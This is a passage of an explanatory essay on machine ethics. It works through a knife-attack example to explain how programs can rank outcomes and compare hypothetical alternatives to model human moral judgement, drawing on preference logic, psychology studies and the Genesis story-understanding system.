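# Representing better and worse outcomes so that a computer can model human moral judgement

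## What it means to rank outcomes as better or worse

Ranking outcomes means saying which are better and which are worse. People routinely do this when they judge conduct. They compare what happened with what might have happened instead, and they judge someone less harshly if the act prevented something worse. Researchers in machine ethics, the part of computer science that deals with programs that take moral considerations into account, want software to make the same comparisons, sometimes to predict how people will judge an act and sometimes to choose between acts. This is difficult because people leave so much of the comparison unstated. They can see that a bruised arm is a better outcome of a fight than a stab wound, but for a program, someone has to specify what it compares, what relation it checks for, and what it may infer when one outcome is worse than another.

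For an MIT doctoral thesis, *Computing moral hypotheticals*, Holmes (2021) built a program that reads short stories, works out what else might have happened in them, and uses those alternatives to judge the characters. The program splits each outcome into its harmful parts and compares those instead of scoring the outcomes. Holmes argues that many outcomes are incomparable, as they are in real life. Other designers often give outcomes numerical scores. A designer who takes either approach has already settled some questions about what "better" means.

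Ben runs at Ana with a knife while Cara stands nearby. The story could end in four ways:

- **A:** Cara twists Ben's arm and he drops the knife. Ben has a bruise.
- **B:** Cara does nothing, and Ben stabs Ana.
- **C:** Cara acts too late. Ben stabs Ana and also ends up with a bruise.
- **D:** Ana gives Ben her savings and he leaves.

Each of these is an outcome, meaning a state of affairs that follows, or would follow, from an act or an omission, as somebody has described it to the program. If the description leaves out whether Ana survives the stabbing, the program has to compare B with D without that information.

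### The relation "at least as good as"

Logicians usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and define the others from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions. X is better than Y when X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. The two are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. A program can therefore determine how any two outcomes compare by checking whether the first is at least as good as the second and whether the second is at least as good as the first.

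| Is X at least as good as Y? | Is Y at least as good as X? | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | X is better | X is B, Y is C |
| No | Yes | X is worse | X is B, Y is A |
| Yes | Yes | Equally good | X is A, Y is A with the bruise on the other arm |
| No | No | Incomparable | Perhaps X is B, Y is D |

The bottom two rows differ, even though neither outcome is better in either of them. The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén noticed the difference in 1957 in *On the Logic of "Better"*, the book usually taken as the start of the subject's formal study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Halldén worked with two senses of "equally as good as". The weak sense means only that neither thing is better, which leaves no room for incomparable outcomes. The strong sense leaves room for them because it requires that whatever is better than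 one thing is also better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is also worse than the other.

This distinction matters in a program because storing a missing verdict as a tie can produce unsupported rankings. Suppose the program ranks A above B and B above C, has no verdict on B and D, and records B and D as tied. Since anything tied with B must also rank below A and above C, the program will infer that D is worse than A and better than C, even though it has no information about the value of Ana's savings.

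That inference relies on transitivity, one of three properties that designers commonly want the relation to have. The simplest is reflexivity, which means that every outcome is at least as good as itself. A program can violate this because it works on descriptions of outcomes. Unless it recognises that "Ben stabs Ana" and "Ana has a knife wound from Ben" describe the same outcome, it could rank one above the other.

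Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A program can therefore infer some rankings instead of comparing every pair directly. Four outcomes make six pairs, for example, but once the program has ranked A above B and B above C, it can infer that A ranks above C.

Transitivity is also the most disputed of the three. One old counterexample has a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so every neighbouring pair seems tied, but to someone who dislikes sugar, the unsweetened cup at one end is clearly better than the sweetest cup at the other. Replacing the grains of sugar with tiny increases in pressure on Ben's arm makes the example a moral one. Another counterexample is a problem for comparing outcomes part by part. An agent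 chooses among three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. The other two colours tie each time. The agent therefore ranks the boxes in a circle, though each comparison looks reasonable by itself.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector with circular preferences over three stamps will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, so after three swaps she holds the stamp she began with and is thirty cents poorer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this works only if she will always give up some money for the next swap, whatever she has already paid. The argument is also about trading, and people don't trade moral outcomes such as stabbings. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued instead that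 transitivity is part of what comparison means, just as it is for "longer than". Transitivity also matters for a practical reason, because a program that ranks A above B, B above D and D above A can't report which of the three is best.

Completeness requires that, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. This rules out the bottom row of the table. A ranking that meets this requirement is a complete ordering, and economists commonly assume that people have one. In the story, D would have to be better than, worse than, or exactly as good as each of the other three endings. Philosophers disagree about whether outcomes can always be compared this way, but people can often choose without a complete ordering. Someone who is sure that A is the best of the four endings can choose it without deciding how a stab wound compares with losing one's savings.

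### What numbers add to a ranking

When a ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, a programmer can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Leaving D aside, A could get 3, B could get 2 and C could get 1. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking, because only the order matters on an ordinal scale.

Saying that A is as far above B as B is above C requires an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as the difference between 27 and 29. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 12 metres is twice 6 metres. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, and they require more information than a ranking contains. Economists have tried to get this information from people's choices between gambles.

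Ordinal numbers are easy to misuse as cardinal ones. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100. The order is right, but a program that adds utilities will treat ten injuries as equal to one death, which is not what most people think and probably not what the person who chose the numbers meant. In the paper's own planning program, each moral consideration has a type of "moral worth" and a transitive preference relation over that type. The worth is a number for a utilitarian consideration, but for a duty it can be whether the agent has kept it, in which case there are no quantities to add.

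### Better outcomes, permitted acts and people to blame

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright sorted the subject's vocabulary into three groups: concepts of value, such as good and better; concepts of duty, such as right and prohibition; and concepts of human psychology, such as want and choice. He admitted that the borders between the groups are not sharp. A ranking of outcomes belongs with the concepts of value, and by itself it does not determine what Cara may do.

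Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, distinguish theories of what is better from theories of which acts are permissible. The simplest rule connecting the two is that an act is permissible if and only if it brings about the best outcome available. Utilitarians accept this rule, but it is itself a moral position, so a programmer who builds it into a model is taking a side in a moral dispute.

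*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines permission for a robot's plan in three ways, which lead to opposite verdicts on Cara even though the ranking of A above B stays the same. The utilitarian definition requires the plan to end in a state at least as good as every other reachable state, so Cara must twist Ben's arm. The deontological definition forbids any plan that contains an inherently bad action. If twisting someone's arm is on the list of bad actions, Cara may not do it, however far A ranks above B. The do-no-harm definition forbids any plan that causes something bad. Twisting the arm fails because it causes the bruise, while standing still passes, provided that Ben, and not Cara's inaction, counts as the cause of the stabbing.

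The utilitarian definition also has a gap. Suppose Cara could talk Ana into paying, so that D is reachable too, and A and D are incomparable. Then no plan ends in a state at least as good as all the others, so the definition permits no plan. A looser definition could permit any plan that ends in a state to which no other reachable state is superior. The two definitions agree when the ordering is complete, so a programmer who assumes completeness may never notice that there is a choice between them.

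Some sets of permissions fit no ranking. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is rude to take the biggest slice of cake at a dinner party. If there is a big, a medium and a small slice, a guest may take the medium or the small one. Once the big slice has gone, the medium slice is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. A ranking of slices would have to put the medium slice both level with the small one and below it. Redescribing the options could remove the conflict, by treating "taking the largest slice on offer" as a different option from taking the same slice when a bigger one is available. But Dietrich and List observe that if the description includes the whole situation, so that no option ever occurs twice, a ranking can trivially reproduce any set of permissions.

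Blame is further still from a ranking of outcomes. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, distinguishes four classes of judgement:

- Evaluations (good, bad) can be about anything, including accidents.
- Norm judgements (permitted, forbidden) are typically about acts that nobody has yet performed.
- Wrongness judgements are about intentional acts already done, and take in the agent's reasons.
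- Blame is about a person. It draws on the outcome, on who caused it and with what intention, and on whether that person could and should have prevented it.

People treat whether an act is permissible and whether it is wrong as different questions. In an experiment that Malle describes, participants read about a runaway train and a person who could switch it onto another track, saving many people at the cost of one. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said it was. Other participants learned that the person had switched the train, and 49% of them called the decision morally wrong. If "wrong" meant only "not permissible", the figure should have been about 35%. The difference is not always this clear, and Malle also cites studies in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were similar.

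The knife story shows that blame need not follow the ranking of outcomes. Outcome C is worse than B because it contains the same stab wound plus a bruise, yet few people would blame Cara more for acting too late than for doing nothing. Ben charges with the same intention in A and B, and only the result differs. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude from a review of the evidence that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on the harm done. On that account, Ben's attack is about equally wrong in both endings, but he attracts more blame in B. People can even approve of an act and think badly of the person who performed it. In one study, participants judged it right to kill one person to save others, but still thought badly of the character of someone who wanted to do so.

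How strongly outcomes affect blame is less certain. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, give the example of a neighbour who cheats on his taxes to pay for his daughter's education. His act seems wrong, but one might hesitate to blame him harshly. Yet when they put 64 scenarios to 145 psychology students, they found no clear sign that intention and outcome weigh differently in judgements of wrongness and blame. Answers may also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a study reported in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, participants saw a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, and 71% completely agreed that the two deserved the same blame, while 59% completely agreed that they deserved the same punishment. The harm in that scenario was to plants, which may have made participants more forgiving.

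### Whose ranking it is

A preference always belongs to some person or group, whereas "better" can be impersonal. Both follow much the same logic, so they are easy to confuse. Ben presumably prefers D to the other endings, since he leaves unhurt and with the money, but he can still know that it is not the morally best one.

It is fairly easy to collect consistent labels for what is good for a person, but those labels are poor evidence about what someone should do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators worked through the same 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what was good for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). On which action was preferable, kappa was only 0.32 to 0.36.

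"Better" has other non-moral senses. The test pairs in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) include options that are better as a matter of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or sound belief, alongside morally better ones. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators chose the intended option and at least four put the pair in the intended class. A program that has learned "better" from a mixture of such cases may not have learned a specifically moral ranking.

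Even a purely moral ranking can serve two purposes: to model how people judge or to settle what is right. The makers of the program Delphi trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrowness of that group, particularly because the makers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgement when it only summarised its data. If most respondents rank A above D, a program that predicts A above D has modelled them correctly. That does not establish that A is better, and more responses of the same kind would not establish it either.

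Researchers can keep the purposes apart by asking separate questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), a study of language models, uses dilemmas in which an observer could report someone, and asks whether it is right to report, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. Malle notes that people's answers to "Would you do it?" also follow a different pattern from their answers about what is permissible, so a program fitted to what people say they would do has learned something other than their moral judgement.

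## Why judging an act requires comparing it with what did not happen

A program that models moral judgement has to rank outcomes, including ones that did not happen. In ending A, Cara twists Ben's arm and bruises him. Someone who heard only that much would probably think badly of her, but people approve because they know that Ben was about to stab Ana. The stabbing never happened, so to reach the same judgement the program has to infer that it would have, and that a stabbing is worse than a bruise.

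The argument for giving such a program a way to rank outcomes has three steps:

1. Many moral judgements depend on hypothetical alternatives, meaning things that someone could have done, or that could have happened, instead of what did.
2. An alternative affects the judgement only if it would have been better or worse than what happened.
3. A program therefore has to compare outcomes before it can use an act's hypothetical context, which is the set of alternatives against which people judge the act.

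In support of the first step, Holmes observes that people forgive harms that prevent greater harms, excuse bad outcomes when every alternative seems worse, and condemn inaction when someone could have done good. Each of these judgements involves a comparison. Even Cara's standing still is a failing only if acting would have turned out better.

The second step is plausible because most alternatives are irrelevant. Cara could have twisted Ben's other arm or worn a different coat. A program could generate thousands of alternatives like these, and none would change what anyone thinks of her. But it would matter if she could have stopped Ben by shouting, because then he would not have been bruised. Even a better alternative may count for little if it was difficult or unlikely to work. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, people blame someone more when that person could easily have acted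 differently and doing so would have made the harm much less likely.

As stated, the second step is slightly wrong, because an alternative can also matter when it would have been exactly as bad. Suppose Cara does nothing, but a second attacker would have stabbed Ana even if Cara had stopped Ben. Her inaction then made no difference to Ana, and people may blame her less for it. The program still has to compare two outcomes to find this out, so the conclusion still holds, provided that the comparison can return "equally good".

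### Holmes's five kinds of case

Holmes built the story-reading program to explain how people take alternatives into account. Holmes's key insight in the thesis is that what else could have happened affects how people understand what did happen. Holmes had already worked on the problem in a master's thesis, *Story-enabled hypothetical reasoning* (2017), which extended a story-understanding system called Genesis. The additions included a program that answers what-if questions and another that compares two stories side by side.

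The doctoral thesis demonstrates the newer program on five kinds of case. This table uses Holmes's kinds, but its stories and comparisons are only illustrations.

| Kind of case | Illustration | Outcomes to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating revenge | Ben breaks Ana's window, so she burns down his house | Ben without a house; Ana without a window |
| Slap on the wrist | A court fines Ben $50 for stabbing Ana | Ben $50 poorer; Ben in prison |
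| Preventive harm | Cara learns that Ben plans to stab Ana tonight and locks him in his room | Ben locked in for a night; Ana with a stab wound |
| Self-defence | Ben attacks Ana with a knife and she breaks his wrist | Ben with a broken wrist; Ana with a stab wound |
| Dilemma resolution | A driver whose brakes have failed hits a parked car to avoid a cyclist | A wrecked car; an injured cyclist |

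In the examples of preventive harm, self-defence and the dilemma, someone does a smaller harm to avoid a larger one, and the comparison counts in that person's favour. Revenge is different because both harms happened. The program compares what Ana did with what provoked her, and it considers something that did not happen only if it also compares her act with an equal reprisal, such as breaking one of Ben's windows.

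The slap on the wrist is a stranger case because people object to the court choosing the better outcome for Ben, a fine instead of prison. The program can compare the two punishments and find that the fine is much lighter. To conclude that the court did anything wrong, it also needs a principle such as "serious crimes deserve serious punishments", which no ranking of outcomes contains.

### Whether imagined alternatives change people's judgements

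Psychologists have tested the first step of the argument by holding the facts of a story constant and varying what people imagine. Byrne and Timmons (2018), in *Moral hindsight for good actions and the effects of imagined alternatives*, ran five experiments on judgements of good deeds. In one story, Ann could run into traffic to save Jill, who has fallen in front of a truck. Participants were more inclined to say that Ann should do it if they learned that Jill had only minor bruises, but no less inclined if they learned that Jill had life-threatening injuries.

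Byrne and Timmons then asked participants to consider what would have happened if Ann had not acted. Participants agreed more strongly that she should have acted when the alternative was worse, and less strongly when it was the same. Both effects appeared even among participants who had already committed to a judgement based on the outcome. This is good evidence for the argument, because what Ann did and what happened to Jill stayed the same and only the comparison changed. It also supports the correction about ties, because considering an equal outcome affected people's judgements too.

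Imagining a worse outcome can also make people judge someone more harshly. Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Counterfactual and semi-factual thoughts in moral judgements about failed attempts to harm*, studied judgements of people who try to hurt somebody and fail. In one case, which Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024) describe in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, a student tries to burn her classmate. Participants thought that such people deserved more blame and punishment after imagining how things could have turned out worse, compared with imagining how the result could have been the same or thinking only about what happened. The effect disappeared when the attacker had a reason for the attempt or when the victim suffered the harm anyway from another cause. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of this research by Byrne (2026), reports that once people can imagine how a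 failed attempt could have succeeded, they blame the person as much as if it had.

So the possibility of a worse outcome counts in Ann's favour and against the student, probably because Ann's worse outcome would have happened if she had not acted, while the student's own act could have led to hers. A program that records only "a worse outcome was possible" can't determine which of them to praise. It has to store how each alternative is connected to the act as well as how it ranks.

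Effron and colleagues explain the reversal differently. They argue that people can think about an alternative either by contrast, which emphasises that it did not happen, or by assimilation, which emphasises that it nearly did. In each case, a better alternative has the opposite effect to a worse one.

| | Contrast | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| Better alternative | Condemn: the person could have been less negligent | Condone: the lie could have been true |
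| Worse alternative | Condone: Saddam Hussein would have abused the prisoners more than American soldiers did | Condemn: the student could have burned her classmate |

On this account, people often choose whichever way of thinking supports the verdict they already want. They also choose how much weight to give an alternative. In one study that Effron and colleagues describe, supporters of Donald Trump and of Joe Biden considered disasters that could have happened under each president, such as a catastrophic cyberattack on the banks. Among those who agreed that the attack had nearly happened under Biden, Trump's supporters blamed Biden more than Biden's supporters did. Both groups had the same alternative in mind and presumably thought a cyberattack was worse than none, so how they ranked the outcomes can't explain the disagreement.

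The comparison sometimes seems to have little effect on blame. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes a study of two people who both contribute to a death, one after the other. The 384 participants put the chance that the victim would still have died at 14.8% without the first person and 22.6% without the second. By that measure the first person made more difference, yet participants tended to blame the second more. Participants who thought the death likely even without the first person blamed him less, as the argument predicts, but the study found no such link for the second person.

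How much people blame someone for an act can also depend on which outcomes they see. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen found that people who saw a harmful outcome rather than a neutral one thought harm had been more probable, and therefore judged the agent more negligent and more culpable. In the plant-harm study from the previous section, *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the outcome's effect on blame was about half as large when participants saw both the lucky and the unlucky outcome. Some of the blame may therefore come from seeing only one outcome. A programmer who fits a model to people's verdicts needs to know which outcomes those people saw.

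The largest effects come from asking people to imagine what would have made an act acceptable. In *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts* (Tepe and Byrne, 2022), participants rated acts such as an airline passenger demanding that the stewardess move him because he doesn't want to sit next to a Muslim. They then completed the sentence "it would have been morally acceptable if…" and rated the act again. According to Byrne, ratings typically rose from around 5–10 to about 45–50 on a 0–100 scale.

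The first experiment had 186 participants, some of whom judged unreasonable acts instead of immoral ones. Twenty seconds was enough to produce a very large shift in ratings (d = 1.69, where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large), and unlimited time did not make the shift larger. A control group that wrote a title for each act barely changed its ratings. Tepe and Byrne found the shift again among 164 students in Istanbul and in an exploratory experiment with 79 people in the UK.

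But only some of these imagined circumstances involve a comparison of outcomes. One participant might suppose that the Muslim man had been acting threateningly, so that moving him protected other passengers. This compares his inconvenience with their safety. Another might suppose that he had been rude, so that the complaint had nothing to do with religion. This changes what sort of act it was, without comparing it with a worse outcome. For the immoral acts in the first experiment, explanations like this one were more common. Participants also gave the second rating in light of the circumstances they had imagined, so they were partly rating a different act. The experiment shows how easily people's judgements change, but it is weaker evidence than the story of Ann that they change because people rank outcomes.

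### Moral judgement also selects the alternatives

People seem to use their moral views to pick out which alternatives to an act are relevant. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe tested this idea in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* with a story about a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife overboard.

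The 400 participants rated how relevant it was that the captain could have decided against it. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.43 for the cargo and 5.72 for the wife. When they rated whether the captain was forced to do it, the averages were 5.56 for the cargo and 2.54 for the wife. The storm was equally dangerous in both versions, so the moral difference seems to have changed what people regarded as a real option. Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern with a professor who takes one of the last pens from a receptionist's desk. When the department's rules forbade this, participants thought it more relevant that the professor could have left the pen, and they were more willing to say that the professor caused the shortage.

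These results don't show which judgement came first. People may have decided that the captain acted freely and only then thought his alternatives relevant, which would also fit the statistics. Phillips and colleagues therefore tried changing relevance without changing the morality of the act. They gave 106 new participants the cargo story and had some of them write about what else the captain could have done. This group rated him less forced (5.46) than a group that only summarised the story (6.17). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only 0.7 points, compared with 3 points between the cargo and wife versions of the story. Writing a paragraph may be a weak way to make an alternative seem relevant, or relevance may explain only part of the original effect.

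People can imagine an alternative and still give it little weight when they judge what caused an outcome. In another of their experiments, 250 people read about Martin, a college football player who fails chemistry. Some described what would have happened if his professor had taught better and held extra office hours, and others what would have happened if the professor had added 30 points to each of Martin's grades and nobody else's. Those who imagined the grade-fixing were more likely to write that Martin would have passed (102 of 132, against 69 of 118). Yet they agreed less that the professor had partly caused him to fail, with an average rating of 1.50 against 2.36. An alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome counted for less when it was improper.

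This is circular for a program, because it needs alternatives to judge the captain but cannot tell which alternatives are relevant until it has some view of what he did.

The program could avoid this circularity by starting with a crude evaluation, such as "throwing a person into the sea is bad", that doesn't depend on how much blame the captain deserves. It could use that evaluation to select alternatives, and only then work out the blame. Phillips and colleagues propose that an alternative seems more relevant the more it replaces something morally bad with something morally good. If they are right, the program needs to know what is better or worse in order to choose the alternatives, as well as to judge the act against them. It therefore needs this information earlier than the three-step argument suggests.

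The program could instead guess a verdict, select alternatives that fit it, revise the verdict, and repeat until nothing changes. However, the final verdict might depend on the first guess. If the program first guesses that the captain is to blame, it will treat his other options as relevant, conclude that he acted freely and blame him. If it first guesses that he is not to blame, it may dismiss those options, conclude that he had no choice and excuse him. The political partisans that Effron and colleagues describe seem to judge in a similar way, so a programmer modelling them might have to tell the program whose side they are on.

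### Flat rules and their exceptions

How often a program needs to compare outcomes depends partly on the moral theory it follows. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek quotes a definition of consequentialism on which an act's rightness depends completely on its consequences relative to those of the available alternatives. On this view, every judgement of rightness requires a comparison. A program that instead followed a flat rule such as "never stab anyone" would only have to check whether the story contains a stabbing, without considering or ranking alternatives.

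People sometimes appear to judge an act without comparing it with a particular alternative. Malle describes an experiment in which participants saw words for actions and decided whether each action was morally wrong. Almost 80% of participants could answer in under half a second on average. They made many mistakes at that speed, but with a limit of 800 milliseconds they wrongly condemned only 10% of the neutral actions and missed 12% of the wrong ones. Each word appeared without a story that would supply a particular alternative for comparison.

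Past conduct can also lead people to judge quickly. *Character-Building Stories* discusses a girl called Amy who has stolen food. In an informal survey, most people thought she might steal a robot too, because she had stolen before. According to the paper, people look for further evidence only if they are motivated enough to think harder. They may then consider why she took the food, and notice that she did not steal a ball from a boy called Jeff.

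Flat rules don't always match people's judgements, because people make exceptions. Malle gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Under the rule "Never hurt your child", this would be wrong, but people don't condemn him, because he is preventing an infection. This kind of exception is usually called necessity, and a program can apply it to the father only if it represents the infection as worse than the pain. Self-defence requires a similar comparison. Most people would let Ana break Ben's wrist to stop him from stabbing her, but not stab him to stop him from pinching her. They would also want to know whether she could have escaped without hurting him.

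Self-defence also has a condition about timing, which a comparison of outcomes does not capture. *Preempting Oneself* (Katz, 2022) discusses the common intuition that people may not strike first at an attacker they know is coming, because the attack is not yet sufficiently under way. Suppose Ana knows that Ben will come for her with a knife tomorrow, and that she can stop him only by breaking his wrist tonight. The outcomes are the same as in ordinary self-defence: a broken wrist if she acts and a stab wound if she doesn't. Yet many people would hesitate to let her do it. Katz finds the intuition odd, but a program that models people's judgements still has to reproduce it. A ranking of outcomes can't do this, because both cases involve the same two outcomes.

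A programmer who lists exceptions one at a time, such as "never bruise, except to stop a stabbing", is still largely ranking harms, because each exception records which of two harms is bad enough that preventing it justifies the other. The list could also be long, since 50 kinds of harm make 1,225 pairs to consider.

Machine learning is a more serious challenge to the three-step argument. The program Delphi, for example, learned from people's verdicts without anyone writing down a betterness relation for it. The argument shows that such a system's verdicts must vary as if it compared outcomes, but not that it contains a separate component for doing so. If its verdicts excuse both a bruise that prevents a stabbing and a stabbing that prevents a bruise, it has not learned how people apply the exception.

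### How many comparisons a program needs

The program can make these comparisons without ranking every outcome. To decide whether Cara did right to twist Ben's arm, it has to rank ending A above ending B, in which he stabs Ana, but it doesn't have to rank C. If Cara's defence is that everything else would have been worse, the program has to compare A with each of the other endings available to her, but not those endings with one another. In a story with ten possible endings, that makes nine comparisons, whereas a complete ordering covers all 45 pairs. Leaving out irrelevant alternatives reduces the number further.

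The comparisons for one story do not have to connect with those for another, either. A program can rank a stab wound as worse than a bruise, and an injured cyclist as worse than a wrecked car, without ranking the bruise against the car. It can also make most of these judgements without utilities, because the exception usually depends only on which harm is worse. The main difficulty arises when people require the prevented harm to be much worse. Few people would let Cara break Ben's arm to save Ana from a fracture that is only slightly more painful, and to model that judgement, the program needs some measure of how much worse one harm is than the other.

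A program with only a few comparisons can lack the one it needs. Suppose the only way Cara could have stopped Ben was to give him Ana's savings without asking her. Whether Cara should have done so depends largely on how B compares with D, and knowing that A is better than B doesn't help.

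## Turning a story into a list of harms

To compare two endings of the knife story, a program first needs a description of each one that lists who came to harm and how. Each entry in the list is a component harm, meaning one separate bad thing in an outcome. For the four endings, the lists might look like this:

| Ending | Component harms |
|---|---|
| A | Ben has a bruise |
| B | Ana has a stab wound |
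| C | Ana has a stab wound; Ben has a bruise |
| D | Ana has lost her savings |

People make lists like these without noticing, and they infer most of the entries from what the story leaves unsaid. "Ben stabs Ana" doesn't mention a wound, but readers assume there is one. "Ana gives Ben her savings" could describe a gift, but if Ben is holding a knife, readers understand that he is robbing her.

### How Genesis reads a story

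*The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) describes how Genesis, the story-understanding system that Holmes extended for a master's thesis, gets from text to harms. It starts with a story of up to about 100 sentences in simple English. A parser called START breaks each sentence into small relations, and Genesis assembles these into an inner language that records each action and its participants. For "Ben stabs Ana with a knife", the action is stabbing, Ben is the agent, Ana is the object, and the knife is attached by the word "with".

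Genesis leaves the meaning of "with" to later rules. If Peter kills Paul with Mary, Mary is an accomplice, but if he kills Paul with a wrench, the wrench is a weapon. The rules can distinguish these cases because WordNet, a large database of word meanings, classifies a person as a living thing and a wrench as an artifact.

Common-sense rules then add what the text leaves out. Winston and Holmes write these in English too, and the wording determines how Genesis uses each rule. The main types are:

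| Type | Example | What Genesis does |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead | Adds the conclusion whenever the conditions are in the story |
| Explanation | If X angers Y, Y may kill X | Links the two events if both are already in the story and the killing has no known cause |
| Abduction | If X murders Y, then X must be insane | Adds the cause to the story, as well as the link |
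| Enablement | X's having a knife enables X's stabbing Y | Adds the prerequisite |
| Censor | If X becomes dead, X cannot become unhappy | Stops other rules from adding the conclusion |

Several deduction rules apply to a single killing. One marks the victim as dead, and another marks anyone dead as incapacitated. A separate rule derives "X harms Y" directly from "X kills Y", and another derives "X angers Y" from "X harms Y". Harm also extends to family members, so someone who harms a wife also harms her husband. In a Mafia version of *Macbeth*, in which Fabiano murders the godfather Vito and takes his place, Genesis added 32 elements to the 35 in the text.

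Finally, Genesis searches the enlarged story for concept patterns. The Revenge pattern requires that X harming Y leads, through any number of causal links, to Y harming X. The word "revenge" doesn't have to appear, and the harm can be anything from a mild insult to a killing. But the chain must be complete. Genesis at first found no revenge in a summary of *Macbeth*, because nothing connected Macbeth's crimes to Macduff killing him. Winston and Holmes had to add the rule that people might kill those who anger them.

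To see how this could work on ending C, suppose that Ana is Cara's sister, and that the text is "Ben stabs Ana. Cara twists Ben's arm." The following rules are an illustration in the style of Genesis, not its actual rules for this story:

1. If X stabs Y, then Y has a stab wound and X harms Y. *Ana has a stab wound, and Ben has harmed her.*
2. If X harms Y and Z is Y's sister, then X harms Z. *Ben has harmed Cara.*
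3. If X harms Y, then X angers Y. *Ben has angered Cara.*
4. If X angers Y, then Y may twist X's arm. *This explains what Cara did.*
5. If X twists Y's arm, then Y has a bruise and X harms Y. *Ben has a bruise, and Cara has harmed him.*

The program now has both parts of revenge, Ben's harm to Cara and her harm to him, and a chain leading from the first to the second. It therefore labels her act as revenge, although she was only trying to save her sister and was too slow. Adding "because Cara wants to stop Ben" to the text would prevent the mistake, since an explanation rule applies only to events with no known cause.

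### Too many Pyrrhic victories

A Pyrrhic victory is a win that harms the winner more than it benefits them. In the original pattern, someone does something that makes them happy, and the act later leads another person to harm them. Genesis found too many Pyrrhic victories with this pattern because so many things count as harm. For example, a politician who wins an election and then gets a rude letter about it would fit the pattern.

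Winston and Holmes solved the problem by replacing "harms" with "incapacitates". They explain that a victory is not Pyrrhic if the original gain was greater than the later loss. The new pattern fits the Mafia story, where Fabiano murders Vito and is happy to become godfather, but the murder also sets off the events that end with Michael killing Fabiano.

The new wording uses incapacity as a crude measure of severity, which leads to other mistakes. Vito's murder also leaves Fabiano's wife, Maria, so distraught that she kills herself. Many readers would count her death among Fabiano's losses. Genesis records it as a harm to him, but it can't make his victory Pyrrhic under the new pattern because it doesn't incapacitate him. Replacing "harms" with "incapacitates" rightly excludes the rude letter but wrongly excludes the loss of a wife. The pattern needs some way to tell how bad the loss was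 compared with the gain.

A list that records only who harmed whom would fail on the knife story for the same reason. Each ending contains one harm. Cara harms Ben in ending A, and Ben harms Ana in ending B. Unless the lists also record that the harm in A is a bruise and the harm in B is a stab wound, no rule for comparing them can show that B is worse.

### Computing consequences with an event calculus

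*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) starts from the available acts instead of a text. Its program simulates each act, derives its consequences, and then evaluates them.

Berreby and colleagues wrote their model in answer set programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. A rule can depend on the absence of a fact, so a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. They chose this kind of logic because new information can also change moral verdicts. An act that looks wrong may look different once someone learns what the alternatives were.

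The simulation uses an event calculus, a set of rules for tracking what is true as events happen. Facts that can change over time, such as "Ben has the knife", are called fluents. An event can start or end a fluent, and otherwise most fluents continue. Events also have preconditions. Suppose that stabbing requires a knife, and that twisting Ben's arm ends the fluent "Ben has the knife". If Cara twists his arm at time 0, Ben no longer has the knife at time 1, so the program works out that he can't stab Ana then. The enablement rule in Genesis uses the same knowledge in reverse to infer from a stabbing that the attacker had a knife.

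To find an act's consequences, the program links events and fluents into chains. If both occur, a fluent is a consequence of an event that starts it, and an event is a consequence of a fluent that it required. None of this involves ethics. A separate module determines which events are good or bad, and another determines which acts are permissible. Berreby and colleagues criticise earlier programs in which the programmer stated that a particular act was intentional killing, because those programs contained the moral conclusion from the start.

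The paper's main example shows the advantage of separate modules. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a terrible disease. One of the treatments, Gamma, kills 30 patients, and 30 of the patients it cures survive only because they receive organs from those who died.

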